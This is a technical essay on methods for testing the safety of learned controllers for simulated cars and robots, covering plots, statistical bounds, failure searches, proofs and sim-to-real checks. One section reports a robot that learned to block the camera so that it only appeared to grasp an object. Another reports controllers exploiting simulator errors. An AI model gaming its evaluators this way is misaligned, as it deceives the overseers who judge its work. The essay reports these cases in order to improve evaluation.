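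The other group saw both controllers act from the same situation. The software followed one controller through a game and checked which action the other would take in each state. When they disagreed, it let the second controller play on separately for a few steps before returning to the first. It then showed the five disagreements that led to the most different outcomes. People in this group did significantly better on all three pairs. The evidence is weaker for the two lower-scoring controllers. Their scores of 55,000 and 50,000 are averages of only ten games each, so it is uncertain which of them is better. An evaluator can make the same kind of video for two car controllers if the simulator can save a state and return to it.

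Amitai and Amir also asked 45 people what simulated highway drivers were trying to do. One driver had learned to keep its distance from other cars, but its highlights happened to show it only in the bottom lane, so many people confused it with a driver that had learned to prefer that lane. In one comparison of paired clips, a driver that had learned to keep a clear lane ahead also happened to have no traffic in front of it, so it drove fast and seemed less careful about distance than it was.

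Showing numbers beside a video can help viewers work out a controller's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to do this for highway and Pac-Man controllers, with or without highlights and with or without a breakdown of the reward the controller expected from each action. The breakdown was more useful than the highlights, although highlights also helped when the controllers had similar priorities. For a safety video, the equivalent would be a running display of reward, cost and distance to the nearest hazard.

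Unsafe behavior may be harder to interpret than safe behavior. In a study for *xSRL* (2024), 270 people watched a simulated robot navigate around obstacles, first normally, then under an attack that forced it to take bad actions, and then under attack with a safety controller that could take over. They also saw one of three kinds of explanation and answered questions about what the robot would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Their answers were correct 48 to 60% of the time for the unprotected robot and 69 to 77% for the protected one. These scores combine all three questions, so they do not show how often people recognized an unsafe robot. Everyone saw an explanation with the videos, so the effect of video alone is unknown.

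### Useful plots

A path drawn over a map of the hazards, with the costly steps in red, shows where the cost came from, but not how long the car stayed in each place. A car that sits in a hazard for 400 steps adds 400 to its cost but appears on the plot as a single dot. Marking the path every 50 steps, or making the red marks larger where the car lingers, solves this.

Near misses are easier to see on a plot of distance over time. If the car is roughly circular with radius ρ, and its center is at xₜ, its margin to hazards with centers hᵢ and radii rᵢ is

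$$m_t=\min_i\big(\lVert x_t-h_i\rVert-r_i-\rho\big).$$

The margin is zero when the car touches the nearest hazard and negative when it overlaps one. It helps to plot speed below the margin, because passing 5 centimeters from a hazard at walking pace is more dangerous than passing at the same distance very slowly. If the car is heading straight for the hazard, dividing the margin by the speed gives the time left before contact. At 0.5 meters per second, a margin of 5 centimeters leaves a tenth of a second.

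A histogram of the smallest margin in each episode can cover all the test episodes in one plot. Suppose two controllers both finish 100 episodes without cost. The first one's smallest margins are mostly between 20 and 40 centimeters, while the second one's are mostly under 3 centimeters. A cost that starts only at the edge of a hazard does not directly penalize small margins, so the second pattern is unsurprising. The comparison also requires testing both controllers on the same layouts, because a crowded layout can force a small margin. For example, a car 20 centimeters wide cannot pass through a 30-centimeter gap with more than 5 centimeters on each side.

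The histogram shows only the smallest margin from each episode, so it should appear beside the count of near misses. An episode with one close pass can have the same smallest margin as an episode with ten.

If the controller has a safety filter, the plot should also mark every step at which the filter replaced an action. A car that never collides but needs 300 corrections in 1,000 steps depends heavily on its filter. The plot should show the size of each correction too, because a slight change in steering matters less than an emergency stop.

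Summaries of these corrections can hide the rare ones. *xSRL* groups similar states and labels the action in each group a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which controller made most of the choices there. If the safety controller made 40% of the choices in a group, the label would still be "task decision". In one test, the labels matched the controller in charge only 59% of the time. Marking each step where the safety controller took over avoids this problem.

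### One episode per method

CRAX's path figure is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it shows only one episode of Point Goal per method. It compares unconstrained PPO with CRPO, which optimizes for higher reward while its estimated cost is within the limit and for lower cost otherwise. Red marks the steps that had a cost. PPO drives straight through hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO goes around most of the hazards and still reaches 31.

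These paths show that a PPO controller crossed hazards at least once, and that a CRPO controller avoided most of them while reaching many goals. They also suggest why PPO averaged a cost of 100.4 and a reward of 36.6, while CRPO averaged a cost of 24.8 and a reward of 33.2. The evidence that CRPO is safer on this task comes from those averages, which cover ten training seeds per method.

The two-goal difference means very little on its own. If the number of goals varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two single episodes would have a standard deviation of about 4.2. Tomilin and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the episodes or the training seeds. The cost in this task rises toward the center of a hazard, but the red marks look the same at the edge as in the middle.

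The figure's second example probably makes CRPO look safer than it was. On the hardest level of Point Circle, the robot earns reward for circling the center at a set distance, but that circle lies outside the permitted area. PPO stays outside for the whole episode. CRPO follows a smaller circle inside the boundary and, according to the caption, "only briefly grazes one hazard."

CRPO's average cost on this level was 25.3, slightly over the budget of 25. PPO's was 99.4, so if PPO usually stayed outside the boundary for all 1,000 steps, each step outside added about 0.1. CRPO's average would then equal about 250 such steps. Unless grazing a hazard adds a lot of cost, the episode in the figure must have had a much lower cost than CRPO's average, and other episodes must have been worse. Showing the median and highest-cost episodes from each training seed would have made this clear.

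### When the picture is misleading

A camera angle can make a failure look like a success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method in which people watch two short clips and choose the better one. The software learns a reward from these choices and trains the controller to increase it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, tests this method on simulated robots and Atari games. One robot that was meant to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

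*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later post on the theory of this problem, points out that the people giving feedback saw the scene from only one angle. Training rewarded whatever looked good from that angle. An evaluator who only watches a finished controller does not select for appearance in this way, but a team that picks the best-looking of 20 saved controllers does, although much more weakly. A second camera would expose the false grasp, and so would a measurement, such as whether the object rises with the hand and stays up for a second.

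A video's frame rate can hide short events. CRAX's Point robot takes 125 steps per second, so a video at 25 frames per second shows every fifth step. A collision that lasts one step, as hard impacts often do, has a one in five chance of appearing in the video, or one in 20 if the video runs at four times normal speed. The evaluator can add a red border that stays on screen for half a second whenever the log records a cost, or slow the video down around those steps.

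The shapes on the screen may also differ from the ones the simulator uses to calculate cost. In CRAX's Reacher task, a robot arm has to avoid flat hazards, but the software checks for overlap only at separate points along the arm. Suppose the points are 2 centimeters apart and the arm's center line passes 2.9 centimeters from the middle of a round hazard with a radius of 3. The length of the center line inside the hazard is

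$$2\sqrt{3^2-2.9^2}\approx 1.5\ \text{cm},$$

which can fit between two points. The video would show the arm touching the hazard while the recorded cost stayed at zero. A deeper overlap would cover at least one point and add a cost. Drawing the tested points and collision shapes over the video lets a viewer see which contacts the simulator counts.

Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what would happen after each action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that the visual realism of these simulators may conceal physical errors. For example, a generated video of a car stopping smoothly in front of a pedestrian might look convincing even if the real car would need twice the distance to stop.

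## What random simulations leave untested

Suppose a simulated car completes 100,000 random test episodes without a collision. The zero-failure bound then puts its collision rate in that simulator below about 3 in 100,000. This is a strong result, but rarer accidents may not have shown up, and the simulator may seldom or never produce some conditions that a real car will meet. No number of episodes covers every possible state. The simulator may also get the physics wrong, or the cost function may leave out something harmful.

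### Rare events

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatality, the number of fatality-free miles needed for a confidence level C is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

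For 95% confidence, this comes to 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to drive further if even one death occurred. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe harms are easier to measure because they are more common. Showing that the rate of reported injuries is below the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles would take about 3.9 million miles.

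Simulation makes these distances more practical to cover. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at ten times real speed, would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days at 25 miles per hour. But the result would apply only to simulated traffic, and a team may not have enough computing power to repeat the test for every version of its controller.

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, then correcting for the difference. Suppose one in 1,000 layouts has a narrow gap directly in front of the car. The evaluator suspects these layouts are dangerous, so half of the test episodes use them.

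| Layout | Normal share | Test episodes | Collisions | Weight of each collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.002 |
| All others | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 1.998 |

The weight is the layout's normal share divided by its share of the test. With p(x) for the normal frequency of layout x, q(x) for its frequency in the test and fᵢ equal to 1 if episode i fails, the estimated failure rate is

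$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_i .$$

In this example, the estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error about a tenth as large. Random testing would need about a million episodes for the same precision. In 2,000 random episodes, the evaluator would expect only two narrow gaps and would have an 82% chance of seeing no collisions.

This works well only if the evaluator correctly identifies the dangerous layouts. Suppose the other layouts also cause a collision in one of every 5,000 episodes. The true failure rate would then be three times the estimate of 1 in 10,000, but 1,000 episodes of those layouts would still have an 82% chance of producing no collision. If one did occur, its large weight would raise the estimate to 11 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but any single test will probably give one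 that is too low.

A safety claim therefore needs an upper bound on the failure rate that includes the ordinary layouts. The 1,000 episodes on those layouts without a failure show only that the controller fails on them at most 0.3% of the time, which is 30 times the estimated rate for all layouts together.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x. They chose starting conditions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the normal frequency of x. This gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure probability if the predictions are right. A starting condition with a predicted failure probability of 4% appears twice as often, relative to its normal frequency, as one with 1%. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as the network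 never predicts exactly zero for a condition that can lead to failure.

### Searching for failures

A failure search looks for conditions that make the controller fail, without measuring how often they occur. The evaluator first lists what the search may change, such as the starting position, floor friction, sensor delay and external pushes. The evaluator also sets a limit on each, because a strong enough push will topple any robot.

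The search also needs a score that gets worse as the controller approaches failure, such as the car's smallest margin to a hazard. A program might run 200 random conditions, keep the 20 with the smallest margins, make small changes to each and run the new versions. It would repeat this until the car hit something or it reached its episode limit. If the score recorded only whether the car collided, nearly all the early episodes would have the same score, and the program would have little basis for choosing which conditions to keep.

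Uesato and colleagues had only that kind of pass-or-fail result, so they trained the predictor on earlier versions of the controller, which had failed more often during training. For each test, the search drew many starting conditions from the simulator's usual distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, across five controllers for each task.

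| Task | Failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car | hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a simulated humanoid upright | falling | 110,000 | 33 |

In the median case, Uesato and colleagues found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The humanoid controller's failure rate was one in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. That is more than the 300,000 episodes used to train the controller. A simpler search, which replayed starting conditions that had caused failures during training, needed a median of about 10,000 episodes.

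These are early results from a small number of controllers. The method also assumes that weaker controllers fail in ways related to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough when those failures are unrelated. Because every starting condition came from the simulator's usual distribution, the search could find rare failures but not failures under conditions the simulator never produces. The evaluator has to add those conditions to find such failures.

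Adding a missing condition to a simulator can reveal failures even without a search for them. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller for TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The controller came from an earlier method that assumed the simulator always responds to a command the same way. They ran the controller 1,000 times from one starting position in a version of the Gazebo simulator with random variation, and it collided 44 times. Without that variation, all 1,000 runs would have followed the same path.

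A search is designed to find failures, so the share of its episodes that fail does not measure the failure rate in normal use. If 30 of 200 searched episodes end in a collision, the evaluator has 30 concrete cases to examine and fix, but the car's normal collision rate is not necessarily 15%. Some of the cases may share a cause, and some may involve conditions that could never occur in practice.

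A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the car fails only in a region covering one part in 100,000 of the possible starting conditions, and the margins nearby are no smaller than elsewhere. A search of 10,000 episodes would have only about a 10% chance of finding that region. The search may also leave out a variable that causes failures, such as glare on a camera. The zero-failure bound does not apply either, because the program did not draw the episodes at random from the distribution of interest.

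Evaluators can check the search by running it on an earlier controller with known faults. If it misses those faults, its failure to find any in the new controller is little evidence that there are none. If it finds them, the search can detect some faults, though the new controller may have different ones.

### Proofs that cover every state

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe from every state in a given set, including states that no test episode has visited. One way is to find a barrier certificate, a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Let g be a model that gives the next state from the current state s, the controller's action π(s) and a disturbance w. The certificate must meet three conditions:

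$$
\begin{aligned}
&B(s)\le 0 &&\text{for every starting state},\\
&B(s)>0 &&\text{for every unsafe state},\\
&B(s)\le 0\ \Rightarrow\ B\big(g(s,\pi(s),w)\big)\le 0 &&\text{for every allowed disturbance } w.
\end{aligned}
$$

The system starts where B is zero or less, and no step can make B positive. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, the system can never reach one.

Suppose the car is heading straight for a hazard x meters away at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by 2.5 meters per second squared. It needs v²/5 meters to stop, so a suitable certificate is

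$$B=\frac{v^2}{5}-x .$$

B is positive when the car can no longer stop in time. If the controller brakes fully as soon as B reaches zero, the stopping distance and the distance to the hazard shrink at the same rate, so B stays at zero until the car stops at the hazard's edge. This proves that the car will not enter the hazard from any starting distance and speed where B is zero or less.

The proof depends on the brakes working as assumed. On a wet floor, they might slow the car by only 2 meters per second squared. A car that starts braking 5 centimeters from the hazard at 0.5 meters per second would then need 6.25 centimeters to stop, and would enter the hazard at about 0.22 meters per second. The proof would still be correct for the model, which would no longer match the real car. Assuming weaker brakes in the model fixes this, but makes the car brake earlier on dry floors too.

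Reachability analysis starts with the set of all possible initial states, calculates a set containing every state the system could reach after one step under any allowed disturbance, and repeats. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe for the number of steps calculated. The calculation can also run backward from the unsafe states to find every state from which some allowed disturbance could lead to a failure. The system can safely start from any state outside that set.

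These calculations quickly become too large. A common method divides the possible states into a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the grid for a car described by its two position coordinates, heading and speed has 100 million points. A grid for a system with eight variables has 10¹⁶. The humanoid in the search experiment has 21 joints, so a grid covering the angle and speed of each would have at least 10⁸⁴ points.

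Approximations reduce the computation but can make the result too cautious. Suppose each step of the analysis adds 1 millimeter of uncertainty to the car's position, and later steps never remove it. After 1,000 steps, the calculated set of positions extends 1 meter too far in every direction. If it overlaps a hazard that the car could never reach, the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

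Stability proofs have the same difficulty. Stability means the system settles toward a desired state, such as an upright pole. To prove it, researchers usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system runs. Han, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) that, without a model, an exact check would have to cover every possible pair of consecutive states. Checking only a grid of points becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

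Han and colleagues use a finite number of recorded runs to give a probability that the system is stable. This probability approaches 1 as the runs become longer and more numerous. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the system settles into a regular pattern. They tested their training method on a simulated cart balancing a pole. Stability in this sense also doesn't rule out collisions, since a car that always returns to its charging station could still hit someone on the way.

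Researchers also train neural networks to act as barrier functions, but a trained network does not establish that a controller is safe until someone has checked the three conditions at every relevant state. If an evaluator checks a million random states and finds no violation, then by the zero-failure bound, at most about 3 in a million states drawn the same way violate the conditions. However, a 1,000-step episode visits 1,000 states, and the controller may spend most of its time in the small region where the violations are.

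Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, point out that scores from learned barrier functions and reachability methods need not match the actual probability of failure, and can be inconsistent or lead to needless caution. When random disturbances always leave some chance of failure, however small, the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero from every state, so it cannot show which states are safer than others.

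Jang and colleagues instead estimate how quickly the chance of staying safe falls over time. For a large number of steps t, the probability of having stayed safe from a starting state x is approximately

$$Z(t,x)\approx c\,\varphi(x)\,\gamma^{t}.$$

Here c is a constant, γ describes the controller as a whole, and φ(x) measures how safe each starting state is relative to the others. The chance of staying safe falls by about 10% every 1,000 steps if γ is 0.9999, and by about 1% if γ is 0.99999. The method learns γ and φ from recorded runs, so its estimates can be wrong, especially in situations those runs seldom include.

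A statistical bound limits how often the controller fails across the simulator's episodes. It requires no knowledge of how the controller or simulator works, but the controller could still fail every time from some starting states if those states are rare enough. A certificate rules out failure from every state in its set, but only for the exact model and disturbance limits in the proof.

Engineers can extend a proof from a simple model to a more detailed simulator by measuring how much the two differ. Sangeerth and colleagues compare the model's predicted next state with the simulator's average next state, for a set of sample states and every available command. They fit a function that stays above the differences, then add allowances for random error and for the states between the samples. They can then design a controller for the simple model, treating the difference as a disturbance.

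The method assumes that the samples cover the whole range of states, that the differences change gradually between samples, and that the variance of the simulator's randomness has a known limit. It can also take a lot of simulation. Suppose the next position varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and the team wants an average within 1 millimeter with an error rate of 1%. The formula used by Sangeerth and colleagues requires 10,000 repeats for each combination of state and command. Their proof gives this error rate for one combination at a time, so covering thousands at once would require more repeats. They also assume that the simulator closely matches reality, which only physical measurements can confirm.

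### Errors in the simulator

Physical trials can show how far a simulator's results are from reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, published in October 2025, combines a small number of them with many simulated ones. The evaluator runs the controller in n real situations and in a simulated copy of each, then runs N more simulations. The estimate of real performance is

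$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}_j}_{\text{extra simulations}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{real}_i-\text{sim}_i)}_{\text{correction from pairs}} .$$

Suppose the car has an average cost of 18 in 5,000 simulated episodes. In 50 paired trials, it averages 25 in reality and 17 in simulation. Adding the difference of 8 to the original 18 gives an estimated real cost of 26. This is over the car's budget of 25, although the simulations alone would have put it well within budget.

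The correction removes the simulator's average error, but the estimate is more precise than physical trials alone only if the simulator predicts in which situations the controller will do well. The differences between real and simulated results have to vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

The experiments tested two robot-arm controllers that had learned from human demonstrations. The first had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and its tests used other objects. The second was π₀, trained further on seven objects.

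| Controller and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, new objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

For the tomato controller, 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations gave 90% confidence intervals that averaged 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for physical tests alone. Each pair covered one object in five starting positions, so 60 pairs required 300 physical attempts. More simulations would have narrowed the intervals very little, because the remaining uncertainty came mainly from the pairs.

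The two π₀ results show how easily the benefit can disappear. Most of the correlation came from including the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Among the three easier positions, the simulation did not help predict which attempts would succeed.

The guarantee also requires the real and simulated situations to come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects, so the reliability of the confidence interval depends on how closely the two sets match.

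The scores measured progress on the task. Rare failures would be much harder to estimate this way. If a fault affects 1% of real episodes and no simulated ones, 60 pairs have a 55% chance of missing it. A million more simulations would not help, because the fault does not exist in the simulator.

### Testing before promotion to production

Paired trials require someone to run the new controller on the real system, which may be too dangerous. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, preprint, November 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require running it there. A controller already known to be safe keeps running in production, the environment where the system does its work. The test uses the safe controller's recorded episodes to estimate the cost that a new controller, trained in simulation, would incur in production.

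This is importance sampling again, but applied to actions instead of layouts. If the current controller π chose action aᵢ in state sᵢ and the new controller is π̃, the cost at step t gets the weight

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)} .$$

Suppose the current controller turns left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. Each recorded left turn multiplies the weight by 1.2. Ten left turns in a row multiply it by about 6.2, while ten choices that each multiply it by 0.8 reduce it to about 0.11. Small differences between the controllers can therefore make the estimate very noisy over a long episode. To limit this, Tangri and Calliess penalize the new controller during training for moving too far from the current one.

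The test calculates an upper bound on the new controller's average cost and updates it as more recordings arrive. The controller passes once the bound falls below the limit. Like the sequential tests used for counting failures, this test stays valid however often the evaluator checks the result.

A controller needs more recordings the closer its average cost is to the limit. Suppose each step costs at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the limit is 25 and the highest allowed weight is 10. For a controller with an average discounted cost of 20, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 1,170 recorded episodes on average at a 5% error rate. If the cost were 22.5, half as far from the limit, the minimum would double. A poor simulator does not weaken the guarantee, but it may produce controllers that need more recordings or never pass.

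The method is meant for a long series of updates. The experiments allowed at most a 10% chance that at least one controller ever put into production would exceed the cost limit, with 2.5% for the initial controller and 7.5% for all later approvals combined. The method releases the 7.5% in shrinking portions (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on) that never add up to more than the whole.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks with 20 training seeds each. A running robot had to obey a speed limit, a Point robot had to avoid 16 hazards, and a third controller had to cross a small frozen lake. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. On all three tasks, the method met its safety requirement and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe, one of which was an older approval test that hardly ever improved the controller. CPO, which learned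 directly in production, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

The "production" environment in these experiments was also a simulation, so they do not show how the method would work on a physical robot. With 20 runs per task, they cannot confirm the 10% figure either. Even 20 runs without a violation would give an upper bound of 13.9%, so the guarantee depends mainly on the mathematical proof and its assumptions:

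- costs have a known maximum, and the weights stay below a chosen limit
- nobody uses recordings from the current controller to train or choose the new one
- the recorded episodes are independent and start from a fixed distribution
- the production environment does not change

The method cuts off true weights that exceed the chosen limit, which can make the estimated cost too low. An evaluator can look for this problem by checking that the average weight at each step is close to 1. Tangri and Calliess note that many production systems run continuously without resets and change over time, which breaks the last two assumptions. The method limits only the average discounted cost, so an approved controller could still have rare but terrible episodes.

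### Shared errors and missing costs

A simulator gives unreliable test results for a controller that has learned to exploit its errors. Wang and colleagues explain that training can favor actions whose results a learned simulator predicts too optimistically. Those actions will also look good in a test that uses the same simulator. A separately built simulator provides a better test if it also covers the conditions of use. The two simulators can still share an error, for example if both model the floor as dry.

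Comparing simulated and real costs cannot reveal a harm that the cost function leaves out. If the car's cost function ignores spilled drinks, the two averages may match while the real car spills a drink in every episode. During physical trials, the evaluator can ask observers to write down anything unacceptable before they see the recorded cost. If an incident on their list has a recorded cost of zero, that is a sign that the cost function is missing something. The team should then revise the cost function and repeat the simulated tests, since the old totals don't include the new harm.

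### The case for random simulation

Random simulation is still the best starting point despite these gaps. It takes little compute, finds common faults quickly and gives valid estimates for the distribution it samples. It also needs no mathematical model or good guess about where failures occur. A team that skips it could spend weeks on a proof or a search before noticing that the car often hits walls.

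Faster simulators have also reduced the need for clever sampling. At the speed of CRAX's robot-arm task, the 330,000 episodes needed to find a rare humanoid fall would take about nine minutes, though a humanoid would probably be slower to simulate. When a team has enough compute, a plain random test is easier to check than importance sampling and also estimates the failure rate.

Random episodes can also help check the other methods. They can show whether a failure predictor misses whole groups of failures, or whether a programming error makes a supposedly proven controller violate its certificate. The evaluator can then use a targeted search, a proof or physical trials to answer the questions that random episodes leave open.

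### The least evidence for each claim

The table gives the minimum evidence for each kind of claim. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee that the claim is true.

| Claim | Least evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Method A tends to produce better controllers than method B | Several training runs of each method with equal tuning, one result per run and an interval for the difference |
| This controller fails in fewer than 1% of the simulator's episodes | 299 new, independent random episodes without a failure, or a longer test planned to allow some |
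| It fails in fewer than one in a million of them | About 3 million random episodes without a failure, or importance sampling with an upper bound that includes the situations thought to be safe |
| It can fail under a particular condition | One failure that the evaluator can reproduce |
| A search found no failure within stated limits | A record of the variables, limits and number of episodes; calling the search thorough also requires showing that it finds known faults |
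| It cannot fail from any state in a given set, according to a model | A certificate or reachability proof for that exact controller, with stated disturbance limits |
| Its average real cost is within the limit | Physical trials in randomly chosen conditions of use, with or without paired simulations, and an upper bound below the limit |
| A new controller's average real cost will be within the limit before anyone runs it there | Enough recordings from a similar, safe controller in the same unchanged environment, with an upper bound below the limit |
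| It will rarely cause serious harm in the world | Enough real operation for the claimed rate, such as 275 million miles without a death to match human drivers, or a proof whose assumptions physical tests have confirmed for the conditions of use |
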